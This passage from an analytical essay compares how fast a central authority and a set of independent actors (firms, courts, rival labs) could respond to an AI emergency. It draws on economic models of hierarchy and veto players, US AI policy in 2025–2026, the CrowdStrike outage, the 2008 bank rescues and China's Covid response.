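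Alonso and colleagues give General Motors as an example. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while each division kept control of its own work. Alonso and colleagues contrast their model, in which divisions can communicate, with an earlier one by Patrick Bolton and Joseph Farrell, in which separate firms could not communicate and decentralization led to delay and duplicated effort.

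AI developers would meet the condition of aligned interests only in some emergencies. Firms that warn one another about an attacker who could strike any of them come close to meeting it. Firms racing to train similar models do not, so an authority that could stop them all would keep its advantage in that case, even if it knew less about each firm.

### Errors in series and in parallel

A hierarchy and a network also make different mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a hierarchy with a polyarchy, a system in which several decision-makers can each approve a project independently. In its polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to a second firm. In its hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it approves to a higher bureau, which makes the final choice. If each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, the polyarchy approves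 it with probability 2*p* − *p*² and the hierarchy with probability *p*². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

Whether it is worse to approve a bad proposal or reject a good one depends on what people need permission to do. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 80% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. If either of two reviewers can approve a release, 96% of safe models and 19% of dangerous ones get through. If both must approve, the figures are 64% and 1%.

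When any one reviewer can order a halt, fewer dangerous models stay in use, but more safe ones go offline. A person worried mainly about catastrophe would therefore want a hierarchy for releases and a polyarchy for brief halts.

Reviewing orders one level at a time also slows a hierarchy. If each of five levels needs ten days on average and starts only when the level below has finished, an order takes 50 days. Five equals who all had to agree, but could deliberate at the same time, would need about 23. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, observed that coordination almost always introduces delays, which probably do more harm when conditions change rapidly. He also argued that concentrating authority makes results more volatile, because more depends on the ability of a few people and nobody can judge that ability reliably in advance. A central authority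 might therefore outperform any network or do much worse, depending on its director.

Sah suspected that hierarchies are especially bad at judging unfamiliar ideas, since reviewers have no past cases to compare them with. When photocopying became feasible, nearly all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for it; Xerox was the exception. The first warning of a new kind of AI danger may seem just as strange. If each of five officials in a chain had an even chance of believing it, all five would pass it on about 3% of the time, whereas if any one of them could act alone, someone would act 97% of the time. Letting junior staff report directly to the director would avoid most of that loss but give her a longer queue of reports to review.

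## What slows a central authority or makes it fail?

Queues and long chains of officials can slow any hierarchy. A public authority also faces legal limits, political leaders who may change their minds, and other people who would like to use its powers.

### Rules, staff and queues

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of American technology. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, it published a rule that would have required exporters to get a license to sell advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with generous exemptions for close allies and caps for most other countries. The rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models, which their developers keep private. Reason, a libertarian magazine, described it as a global licensing regime and criticized the new Trump administration for letting it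 go ahead.

Commerce announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. That was 118 days after the rule was published and two days before exporters had to comply with its main requirements.

The bureau had issued the rule quickly by federal standards, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it skip the usual public comments before a rule takes effect. It then gave firms 120 days to prepare, which is reasonable for a licensing system that covers most of the world but very long for an emergency. The new administration needed nobody's consent to drop the rule, yet it took 113 days to announce that it would. In the meantime, chip sellers had to plan for both outcomes.

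Defenders of central authority can reply that nobody would write a global licensing rule in an emergency. In June 2026 the same bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign access to one of its models, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). In an interview described in Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026), Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model that the government had found to be jailbroken, meaning that someone had bypassed its safeguards. But those two hours cover little more than the decision, because they leave out the time it took to find the flaw and for officials to believe the report.

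Quick decisions also depend on staff who already understand the models. The Commerce Department's small center for testing models, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The center hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now also runs the center.

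Disagreement within a central authority can delay its orders. On May 21, 2026, President Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing frontier models that would have given the government up to 90 days of access before release. His officials disagreed about its effect on innovation, and on June 2 he signed a version with up to 30 days of access, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Officials then had 60 days to write the details.

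These are short periods for a government, but models change a good deal in that time. METR's latest figures suggest that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 110 days. At that rate, it grows by almost half in 60 days and by another fifth during a 30-day review. It would have grown by about three quarters during a 90-day review. Ninety days is longer than a product cycle, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

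Reviews can also pile up. A team that reviews one model at a time and spends 30 days on each can handle about 12 a year. If six developers each released a model every two months, the team would face 36 a year.

One way to limit delay is to set a deadline for reviews. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make reviews mandatory and give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer may release the model if the government doesn't finish in time. But an overloaded agency would then let some dangerous models through unexamined. Outside testers could share the work, though Gottheimer says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

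Some reviews may be much shorter than the limit. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. The public got the model thirteen days later, on July 9.

### What capture means

An authority with enough staff and money may still be slow because someone wants it to be, or fast for the wrong reasons. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries seek out regulation and usually get it designed for their own benefit, for instance to keep competitors out. They can do this because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread thinly. A rule that moves $100 million from 100 million people to one company costs each of them a dollar, so the company will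 lobby for it with little opposition.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a higher standard of proof. It defines capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and effort, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A company that persuades an agency with a good argument hasn't captured it. To prove capture, an investigator needs a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it.

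Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but less than it should. Firms may also use their influence to weaken rules instead of turning them against competitors.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, whose main worries were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy and ten influence over academics. The interviews show how experts think companies exert influence, but they don't measure how much that influence changed any law.

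The June 2026 order shows how hard capture is to prove. The final version shortened the review from 90 days to 30 to address industry concerns, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Policy moved in the direction companies wanted, but a 90-day wait might also have delayed useful models without improving safety, in which case the shorter review served the public too.

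### The unpublished framework

The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models before release. Officials finished the framework on August 1 but had not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026) listed what was still unknown about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework mostly from people who attended a White House meeting on August 4. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes models with open weights. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and the developer's employees would have limited access to a model during its review. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For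 AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the NSA's director has the final say on which models the framework covers.

Two of these features affect how soon the government would notice a danger. Officials asked to receive models as close to release as possible, so a developer might have used a model for months in its own research, where an intelligence explosion would begin, before the government saw it. Nobody would review open weights under the framework, although a developer can't recall them once they're released.

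More than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish its AI review framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the progressive group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, which rarely agree about regulation.

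Accounts differ on who attended the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who mentioned several smaller companies alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

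The framework does not clearly help the incumbents. Stigler would expect them to want burdens that fall on newcomers, but here the leaders are asked to wait up to 30 days, while developers who publish their weights are exempt. Nolan reports that some smaller firms think the exemption will help them catch up, while others fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved."

The administration can also point out that the order rules out mandatory licensing and that its own officials worry about capture. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. Michael made a similar point in September, when he also opposed government ownership of AI companies, according to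 BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He would rather enforce existing laws when products fail than regulate in advance.

That is a fair objection to a large licensing agency, but it doesn't justify keeping the framework secret. Officials may have good reasons to hide the tests, since a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. They could still publish who reviews a model, how long the review may take and how a company can object. Until they do, nobody outside can apply Carpenter and Moss's test to the framework.

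### Export controls as a threat

In the October interview, Michael said the government could use export controls to keep AI companies in line if they did not cooperate. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of certain technologies, and said the executive branch had many other tools. If a real problem arose, he said, "I think you can count on this administration, this president to act with urgency."

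His argument is serious in a fast takeoff. Congress might take months to write a law, whereas the president already holds these powers. A credible threat of an order may also be enough, because it gives a company a reason to withdraw a dangerous model itself.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that the same freedom of action would let a president punish a company for its politics. It argues that no statute limits these interventions to the riskiest uses of AI, and that the government need not publish its reasons or meet any set threshold, so a company has little to challenge in court. Cato sees this as an opening for cronyism and abuse. This is capture by a ruler, which Carpenter and Moss's definition leaves out because it concerns capture by industries.

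Companies can challenge some government decisions in court. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The case was unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An export order is harder to contest, because the 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the statute that normally governs judicial review of agencies.

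Critics may suspect that the government moved so fast in June because it was already quarreling with Anthropic. One case can't settle that, but the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence against it, since the administration pressured OpenAI too. If an authority did take two hours to stop its opponents and two months to stop its friends, it would respond slowly whenever the danger came from a friend.

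The threat could slow reporting as well. Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, where his duties include how the laboratories report incidents. A company with bad news would therefore report to an official who has threatened to punish companies. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that someone in that position will withhold information. Whether companies do so depends on the chance of being found out, and another vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said the government won't simply wait for companies to report on themselves. The task force was considering independent checks in October, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Without such checks, the threat gives companies a reason to obey orders, but also a reason to hide the problems that would lead to them.

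### One faulty file

Even an honest and well-staffed authority can be a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. A clear recent example is CrowdStrike, a private company whose Falcon software protects corporate computers from attack.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small update to Windows computers to help its security software, Falcon, recognize a new kind of attack. The update told Falcon to read a twenty-first input when it had only 20. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the invalid memory read crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. Many belonged to hospitals, banks and airlines, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

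CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This central fix protected computers that came online later, but most of those that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to receive it. Technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file, and if the disk was encrypted they first needed a 48-digit key. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on July 25 that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again, and the company put the figure at about 99% on July 29.

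CrowdStrike corrected its own file very quickly, but repairing the damage took thousands of people more than a hundred times as long. Those people were spread across the firms that owned the computers, and CrowdStrike could not do the work for them. An AI authority that wrongly ordered every hospital to shut off its software might face the same problem. It could cancel the order in a minute, but the hospitals would still have to restart their systems one by one.

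Central control made the damage widespread because every customer received the same file at nearly the same time. Firms with other security software kept working. Where there is no alternative, one error can stop everyone, as happened in 2020 when the US government's first Covid-19 tests were faulty.

CrowdStrike had let its customers delay new versions of the program itself, but not these small updates. After the crashes, it began releasing the updates in stages. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines and watched them for two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided its engineers noticed the problem in time. Everyone else would have gone two more hours without protection against the new attack. That delay is usually worth accepting, but it might not be if the attack is already spreading.

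### What safeguards cost in speed

Supporters of a central authority can accept all this and reply that a good design would include backups, expiry dates and outside review. How much each of these slows the authority depends on when it operates.

Suppose the central authority in the earlier made-up comparison is one official, and she has a colleague who is as fast and as fallible as she is, but whose errors are independent of hers.

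| Who may order a halt | Average wait | False alarm when nothing is wrong | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 10 days | 10% | 20% |
| Either of two | 5 days | 19% | 4% |
| Both, working at the same time | 15 days | 1% | 36% |
| Both, one after the other | 20 days | 1% | 36% |

Adding a backup who can act alone halves the wait but causes more false alarms. Requiring a second signature adds five or ten days and makes the authority miss more dangers. The backup also makes the authority a little more like a network, since two people can now act without each other's consent.

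An expiry date does not delay an emergency order. In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. An AI authority could halt a model on the same terms, and a mistaken halt would end automatically if nobody could justify renewing it.

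A sunset clause on the authority itself is harder to time. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, after which Congress would have to renew the provision. At the rate METR has recently measured, the length of tasks AI can finish would double about ten times in three years, a thousandfold increase. A project that abused its power early in that period might be beyond anyone's control by the end. If the clause ran for only a few months, Congress would have to keep voting to renew the authority, which might lapse during a crisis, as funding for the US registry of software vulnerabilities nearly did in 2025.

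Reviewing an order before it is issued delays the response by as long as the review takes. Reviewing it afterwards causes no delay and speeds up correction, but only if the authority gives its reasons to someone independent who can overrule it. Appointing such reviewers also takes time, so it has to be done before the emergency. Six companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, that promised outside auditors and independent board committees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they later agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to aim for the committees to first meet by January 31. Those dates are 93 and 124 days after the signing, and at METR's rate the leading models would by then be finishing tasks about twice as long as when the companies signed.

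## What slows pluralist checks?

The White House and the six companies that signed the accord took 65 days to set dates for steps the companies had already promised, even though all the parties were willing. A response that needs the consent of people who disagree can take far longer or never come, and this is the best reason to doubt that many separate actors could handle an emergency.

### Why groups that must agree get stuck

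The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart.

When several bodies must all agree, the most extreme preferences matter more than the number of bodies. Suppose three bodies must agree on the length of a pause in AI training. They prefer 10, 30 and 60 days, and each accepts any length closer to its preference than the current one. If no pause is in force, the first body will accept only a pause under 20 days, even though the other two want at least 30. If they agree on 15 days, they can't change it later, because the first body would reject a longer pause and the other two would reject a shorter one. Starting from no pause, adding a fourth body that prefers 40 days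 makes no difference, but adding one that prefers two days limits the pause to under four days.

Tsebelis's theory predicts whether a policy can change, not how long the change will take. If a disaster convinced all three bodies that they needed 60 days, they could agree quickly.

Groups sometimes delay a decision even when they all know that waiting is harmful. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen's *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991) models why governments let debt and inflation grow when a later remedy will cost more. In the model, two groups agree that taxes must rise, but each wants the other to pay most of the increase. Neither knows how much the crisis is hurting the other, so each holds out, hoping the other will give way first, until the group that suffers more does. They have no reason to wait if they would split the increase evenly, and they hold out longer when the split is more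 uneven.

In a simplified version, both sides know the costs. Suppose each day of crisis costs each group $1 billion, and the group that gives way will pay $20 billion more than the other. Holding out for another day pays off only if the other side has at least a 5% chance of giving way that day. If both give way at that rate, the standoff lasts ten days on average and costs them $20 billion in total, as much as they were fighting over.

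When decision-makers disagree, the outcome depends on the default. Fritz Scharpf's *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) studied German federalism and the European Community, where central decisions needed the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of member governments. When they failed to agree, the old policy continued. The Community kept paying farmers to produce surpluses because governments that gained from the payments could block reform. They could also block any change to the voting rules, which is why Scharpf called it a trap. In AI, training continues by default, so disagreement favors whoever wants to keep going. If developers needed unanimous permission to start a training run, disagreement would instead prevent it from starting.

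### The rescues of September 2008

The 2008 financial crisis included both kinds of decision within a single month. On Friday, September 12, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York learned that AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of other firms' debt, was running short of cash. On Monday, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and rating agencies downgraded AIG. Private banks tried to arrange a joint loan but gave up on Tuesday. That evening the Federal Reserve, which needed only the votes of its own five governors, agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a stake of almost 80%.

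The Treasury's plan needed approval from Congress. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent lawmakers a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on banks' bad mortgage assets, with a clause that would have stopped courts from reviewing his decisions. The House rejected an amended bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 fell 8.8% that day, a loss of over $1 trillion. The Senate passed a revised version on October 1, and the House followed on October 3, with 58 more votes in favor than four days earlier. President Bush signed it that afternoon.

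This fits Alesina and Drazen's model fairly well. The market's fall made holding out more expensive, and enough members gave way.

The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. The index recovered about 5% the next day, then fell 18% in the week after the bill became law, so the trillion-dollar drop is a poor measure of what the four days cost. John Taylor argued in *Getting Off Track* (2009) that stress in lending between banks grew more after officials presented their sketchy plan than after Lehman failed. On his account, the government's confusion did more harm than the vote. Others reply that the effects of Lehman's failure took time to spread. *Paulson's Gift*, by Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales (2010), estimated that the bank rescue announced in mid-October produced a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion. That suggests that losing the rescue altogether would have been very costly,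 but it doesn't show how much an earlier vote would have saved.

The Treasury also contributed to the delay. Paulson sent his proposal 38 days before the first banks received money on October 28. Congress took 13 of those days, and the Treasury, which switched from buying bad assets to buying shares in banks, took the other 25.

The Federal Reserve was quick partly because Congress had consented in advance, by giving it emergency lending powers in 1932. Correction was much slower. In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from rescuing a single failing firm this way again. AIG's shareholders also sued, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no right to take the shares, but he awarded no damages and an appeals court later threw out the ruling.

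### Why rival AI companies don't stop alone

AI companies face a standoff like the one in Alesina and Drazen's model, because the first to pause bears most of the burden. At METR's recent rate, if a company paused alone for 110 days, rivals that had been level with it could by then complete tasks twice as long as it could. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

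An agreement among AI labs to stop together would solve this, but it might be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering its purpose, and a joint pause looks much like such a deal. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

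The legal risk of a pause depends on how firms design it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that a developer stop certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers do the same once notified. Felstead sees little legal risk if each firm decides for itself, much more if firms sign a contract, and a level in between if a shared auditor triggers the pauses. Commitments, notices and penalties would make a pause credible to rivals, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A firm's lawyers might advise against taking part even if they expected to win, because a case could last years and the firm could owe triple damages if it lost.

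Lawyers disagree about how much safety coordination antitrust law prevents. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate implies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court would view firms that fund safety research together but set their own timetables very differently from firms that agree to slow down. The law is therefore a serious obstacle to joint limits, but much less of one to sharing research.

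A binding government order would remove the antitrust problem, because firms that obey the law are not conspiring. This gives a central authority a clear advantage over firms that must bargain.

### The attempts at joint restraint in 2026

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to pause.

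Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12. He wanted to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up, though not to halt training. His plan had three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
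- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman made the same promise that day, and that companies in Europe would have nobody to ask for an antitrust waiver.

Limits agreed between companies met resistance almost at once. Within eight days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI and citing the companies' own public statements as evidence (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

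Critics on the left and right shared that suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would strangle new companies, and questioned the evaluators' independence because Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These doubts are reasonable, since a pact to slow dangerous research could be worded much like one to protect leading companies' profits.

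The White House accord followed on September 29. It was voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He now asked for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following such rules voluntarily. CNA reported that on December 3 the accord's signers promised the White House they would have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. None of the commitments on the White House's list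 limited the pace of development.

Eighty-two days after Amodei's first essay, the step that a company could take alone was under way, but the limits that needed rivals' consent were not. The number of actors does not fully explain this, because President Trump also opposed a slowdown, and he heads the government that would have to impose one in the United States. Giving him the decision, instead of letting each company veto it, would have removed the antitrust problem but still produced no pause.

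### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

Joint action is easier when few people have to take part. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 incidents involving self-driving cars with 296 involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations, and regulators in several states investigated. Reported incidents returned to their usual level within six to twelve months. This was possible because a few companies ran identifiable fleets under government permits. Deepfake software had no comparable owners, and no regulator could recall it because anonymous users had copied it thousands of times. One measure of deepfake risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data.

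Policies at a single platform seemed to work better than broad declarations. TikTok's August 2020 rules coincided with a fall of 1.78 standard deviations in measured risk, but later measures such as the EU's AI Act had either no effect or the opposite of the intended one. However, TikTok acted before the surge, when there was less to suppress.

The data have other weaknesses. They come from press reports, which matched California's mandatory collision records for self-driving cars hardly better than chance. The quick recovery after 2018 may partly reflect journalists losing interest. The researchers had to estimate deepfake use from the popularity of software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

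Even so, the contrast makes sense, and it does not favor a central authority as such. Uber stopped its own cars, while even an agency with sweeping powers would have struggled to find every copy of a deepfake program. The difference was whether a few operators could switch the system off. Frontier training resembles the self-driving case for now because only a few companies do it. Once someone publishes a dangerous model's weights, the problem becomes more like deepfakes.

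### Acting without consent

Veto players can block only actions that need their agreement. A researcher can publish a flaw, a customer can sue, and a cloud company can refuse service under its own contracts, all without persuading a rival or a legislature. These actions fit the favorable case of the earlier model of five independent actors, in which the response is as fast as the quickest actor. The argument from vetoes therefore applies only to joint action, which a race between several developers may require.

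Separate actors can also use this freedom against each other. The four consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown needed no one's permission, and a court may take years to rule. Until then, every company that considers a joint pause has to take their lawsuit into account.

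## Did centralized states act faster in past emergencies?

At about 2 a.m. on January 23, 2020, Chinese officials announced that trains, flights and buses out of Wuhan would stop at 10 a.m. The lockdown closed off 11 million people, and no lawsuit could have delayed it. But a Wuhan hospital had reported an unusual cluster of pneumonia 27 days earlier.

Covid-19 is the best available test of whether central control speeds up a response, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months and chose from the same short list of measures, such as closing schools. Other countries learned of the danger from China, which had to discover it itself, so their experience is better evidence of how fast governments decide and act than of how fast they detect a threat.

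### Twenty-seven days in Wuhan

The earliest known patients fell ill in December 2019. On December 27, Zhang Jixian's hospital passed on her report of several strange cases to the district health authorities. Three days later Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at another Wuhan hospital, shared a laboratory report that pointed to a coronavirus like the one behind SARS, which had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The report reached her colleague Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, who warned former classmates in a private chat that evening.

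On January 1, 2020, Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors. Two days later they made Li Wenliang sign a letter of reprimand, and Ai Fen's superiors reprimanded her too. Any doctor in the city who saw another suspicious case that week had a good reason to keep quiet. Li caught the virus and died on February 7.

| Date | Event | Days since the first hospital report |
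|---|---|---|
| December 27 | A hospital reports the cluster | 0 |
| December 31 | The city announces 27 cases and says it has no clear evidence of spread between people | 4 |
| January 3 | Police reprimand Li | 7 |
| January 11 | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the virus's genome | 15 |
| January 14 | National officials warn provincial officials in private | 18 |
| January 20 | Zhong Nanshan, a leading lung specialist, confirms on state television that the virus spreads between people | 24 |
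| January 23 | Wuhan locks down | 27 |

The lockdown came only three days after the public confirmation, so most of the delay came before the confirmation. An April 2020 Associated Press investigation described the private warning on January 14 and the six days of public silence that followed. It also found that the authorities registered no new cases between January 5 and January 17, although sick people kept arriving at hospitals.

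Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, explained the silence on state television on January 27, saying that as a local official he could release such information only after receiving authorization. Chinese law did allow only the national health authorities and those they authorized to announce epidemics. But Zhou also had a motive to blame his superiors, who blamed local officials and removed the Communist Party chiefs of the city and the province in February. Both accounts have information being held up within the government and differ only on where.

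China had tried to remove that bottleneck. After SARS, which officials had concealed for months, the government built an online system through which hospitals could report suspicious infections directly to the national disease control center. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. The central government could have learned of the danger sooner if the people beneath it had not feared giving it bad news.

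People outside the chain of command spread the information faster. Li's warning leaked online, and an official at Taiwan's disease control agency read it on a discussion forum before dawn on December 31. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan that day. In Shanghai, Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory published the genome without official permission, which let scientists abroad start developing tests and vaccines. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

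Using a simulation, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed the same measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had imposed them three weeks earlier. But no government would have locked down a city of 11 million over the first handful of cases, and an open government might also have hesitated over a new disease and ambiguous evidence. Italy found its first local outbreak on February 21 and took until March 9 to announce a national lockdown, even though it had seen what happened in Wuhan. Still, China's officials could have told doctors to wear masks and the public to avoid crowds with almost no expense or disruption.

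### The late exit from zero-Covid

Once China's leaders decided to act, they did so on an enormous scale. Builders put up a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan in about ten days, and the government sent more than 40,000 medical workers to Hubei province. Wuhan's lockdown ended after 76 days. For almost three years, under its zero-Covid policy, China answered every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. Its official death toll in early December 2022 was a little over 5,200, while the United States had passed one million. Even if China's count missed many deaths, its toll would still be far lower.

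The same policy became much harder to sustain when the more contagious Omicron variant arrived. Shanghai spent about two months under lockdown in spring 2022 and the economy suffered, but President Xi Jinping had tied his reputation to zero-Covid, and no rival party or newspaper could campaign for a change. Protests broke out in several cities in late November. On December 7 the government dropped most restrictions, just as winter began and before more than about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster shot.

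In the five weeks after China ended its zero-Covid policy, the government reported about 60,000 Covid deaths in hospitals. Xiao, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) that there were 1.87 million extra deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, about thirty times as many. They extrapolated from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches, so their range is wide, from 0.71 million to 4.43 million.

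China's central government kept its zero-COVID policy for months after the case for preparing an exit had become strong, then ended it too quickly, within a few days and without preparation. Many people would have died of Omicron after any reopening, but more boosters for the elderly would have saved some of them.

Democracies also found it easier to impose restrictions than to lift them. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) tracks daily COVID restrictions in the wealthy countries of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) from January 2020 to March 2022. Governments copied one another when they tightened restrictions but not when they reopened, according to the summary *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*.

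### One American test and many Korean ones

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first COVID-19 cases on January 20, 2020. Both relied on central agencies to approve tests, but the agencies used that power differently.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test and sent it to state laboratories in early February. Many laboratories couldn't use it because one part of the kit reacted even to samples that contained no virus. Hospitals and universities could have filled the gap, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily left them mostly free to use tests they had developed themselves. But after the health secretary's emergency declaration of February 4, they needed the FDA's authorization first, under a procedure intended to speed up new tests.

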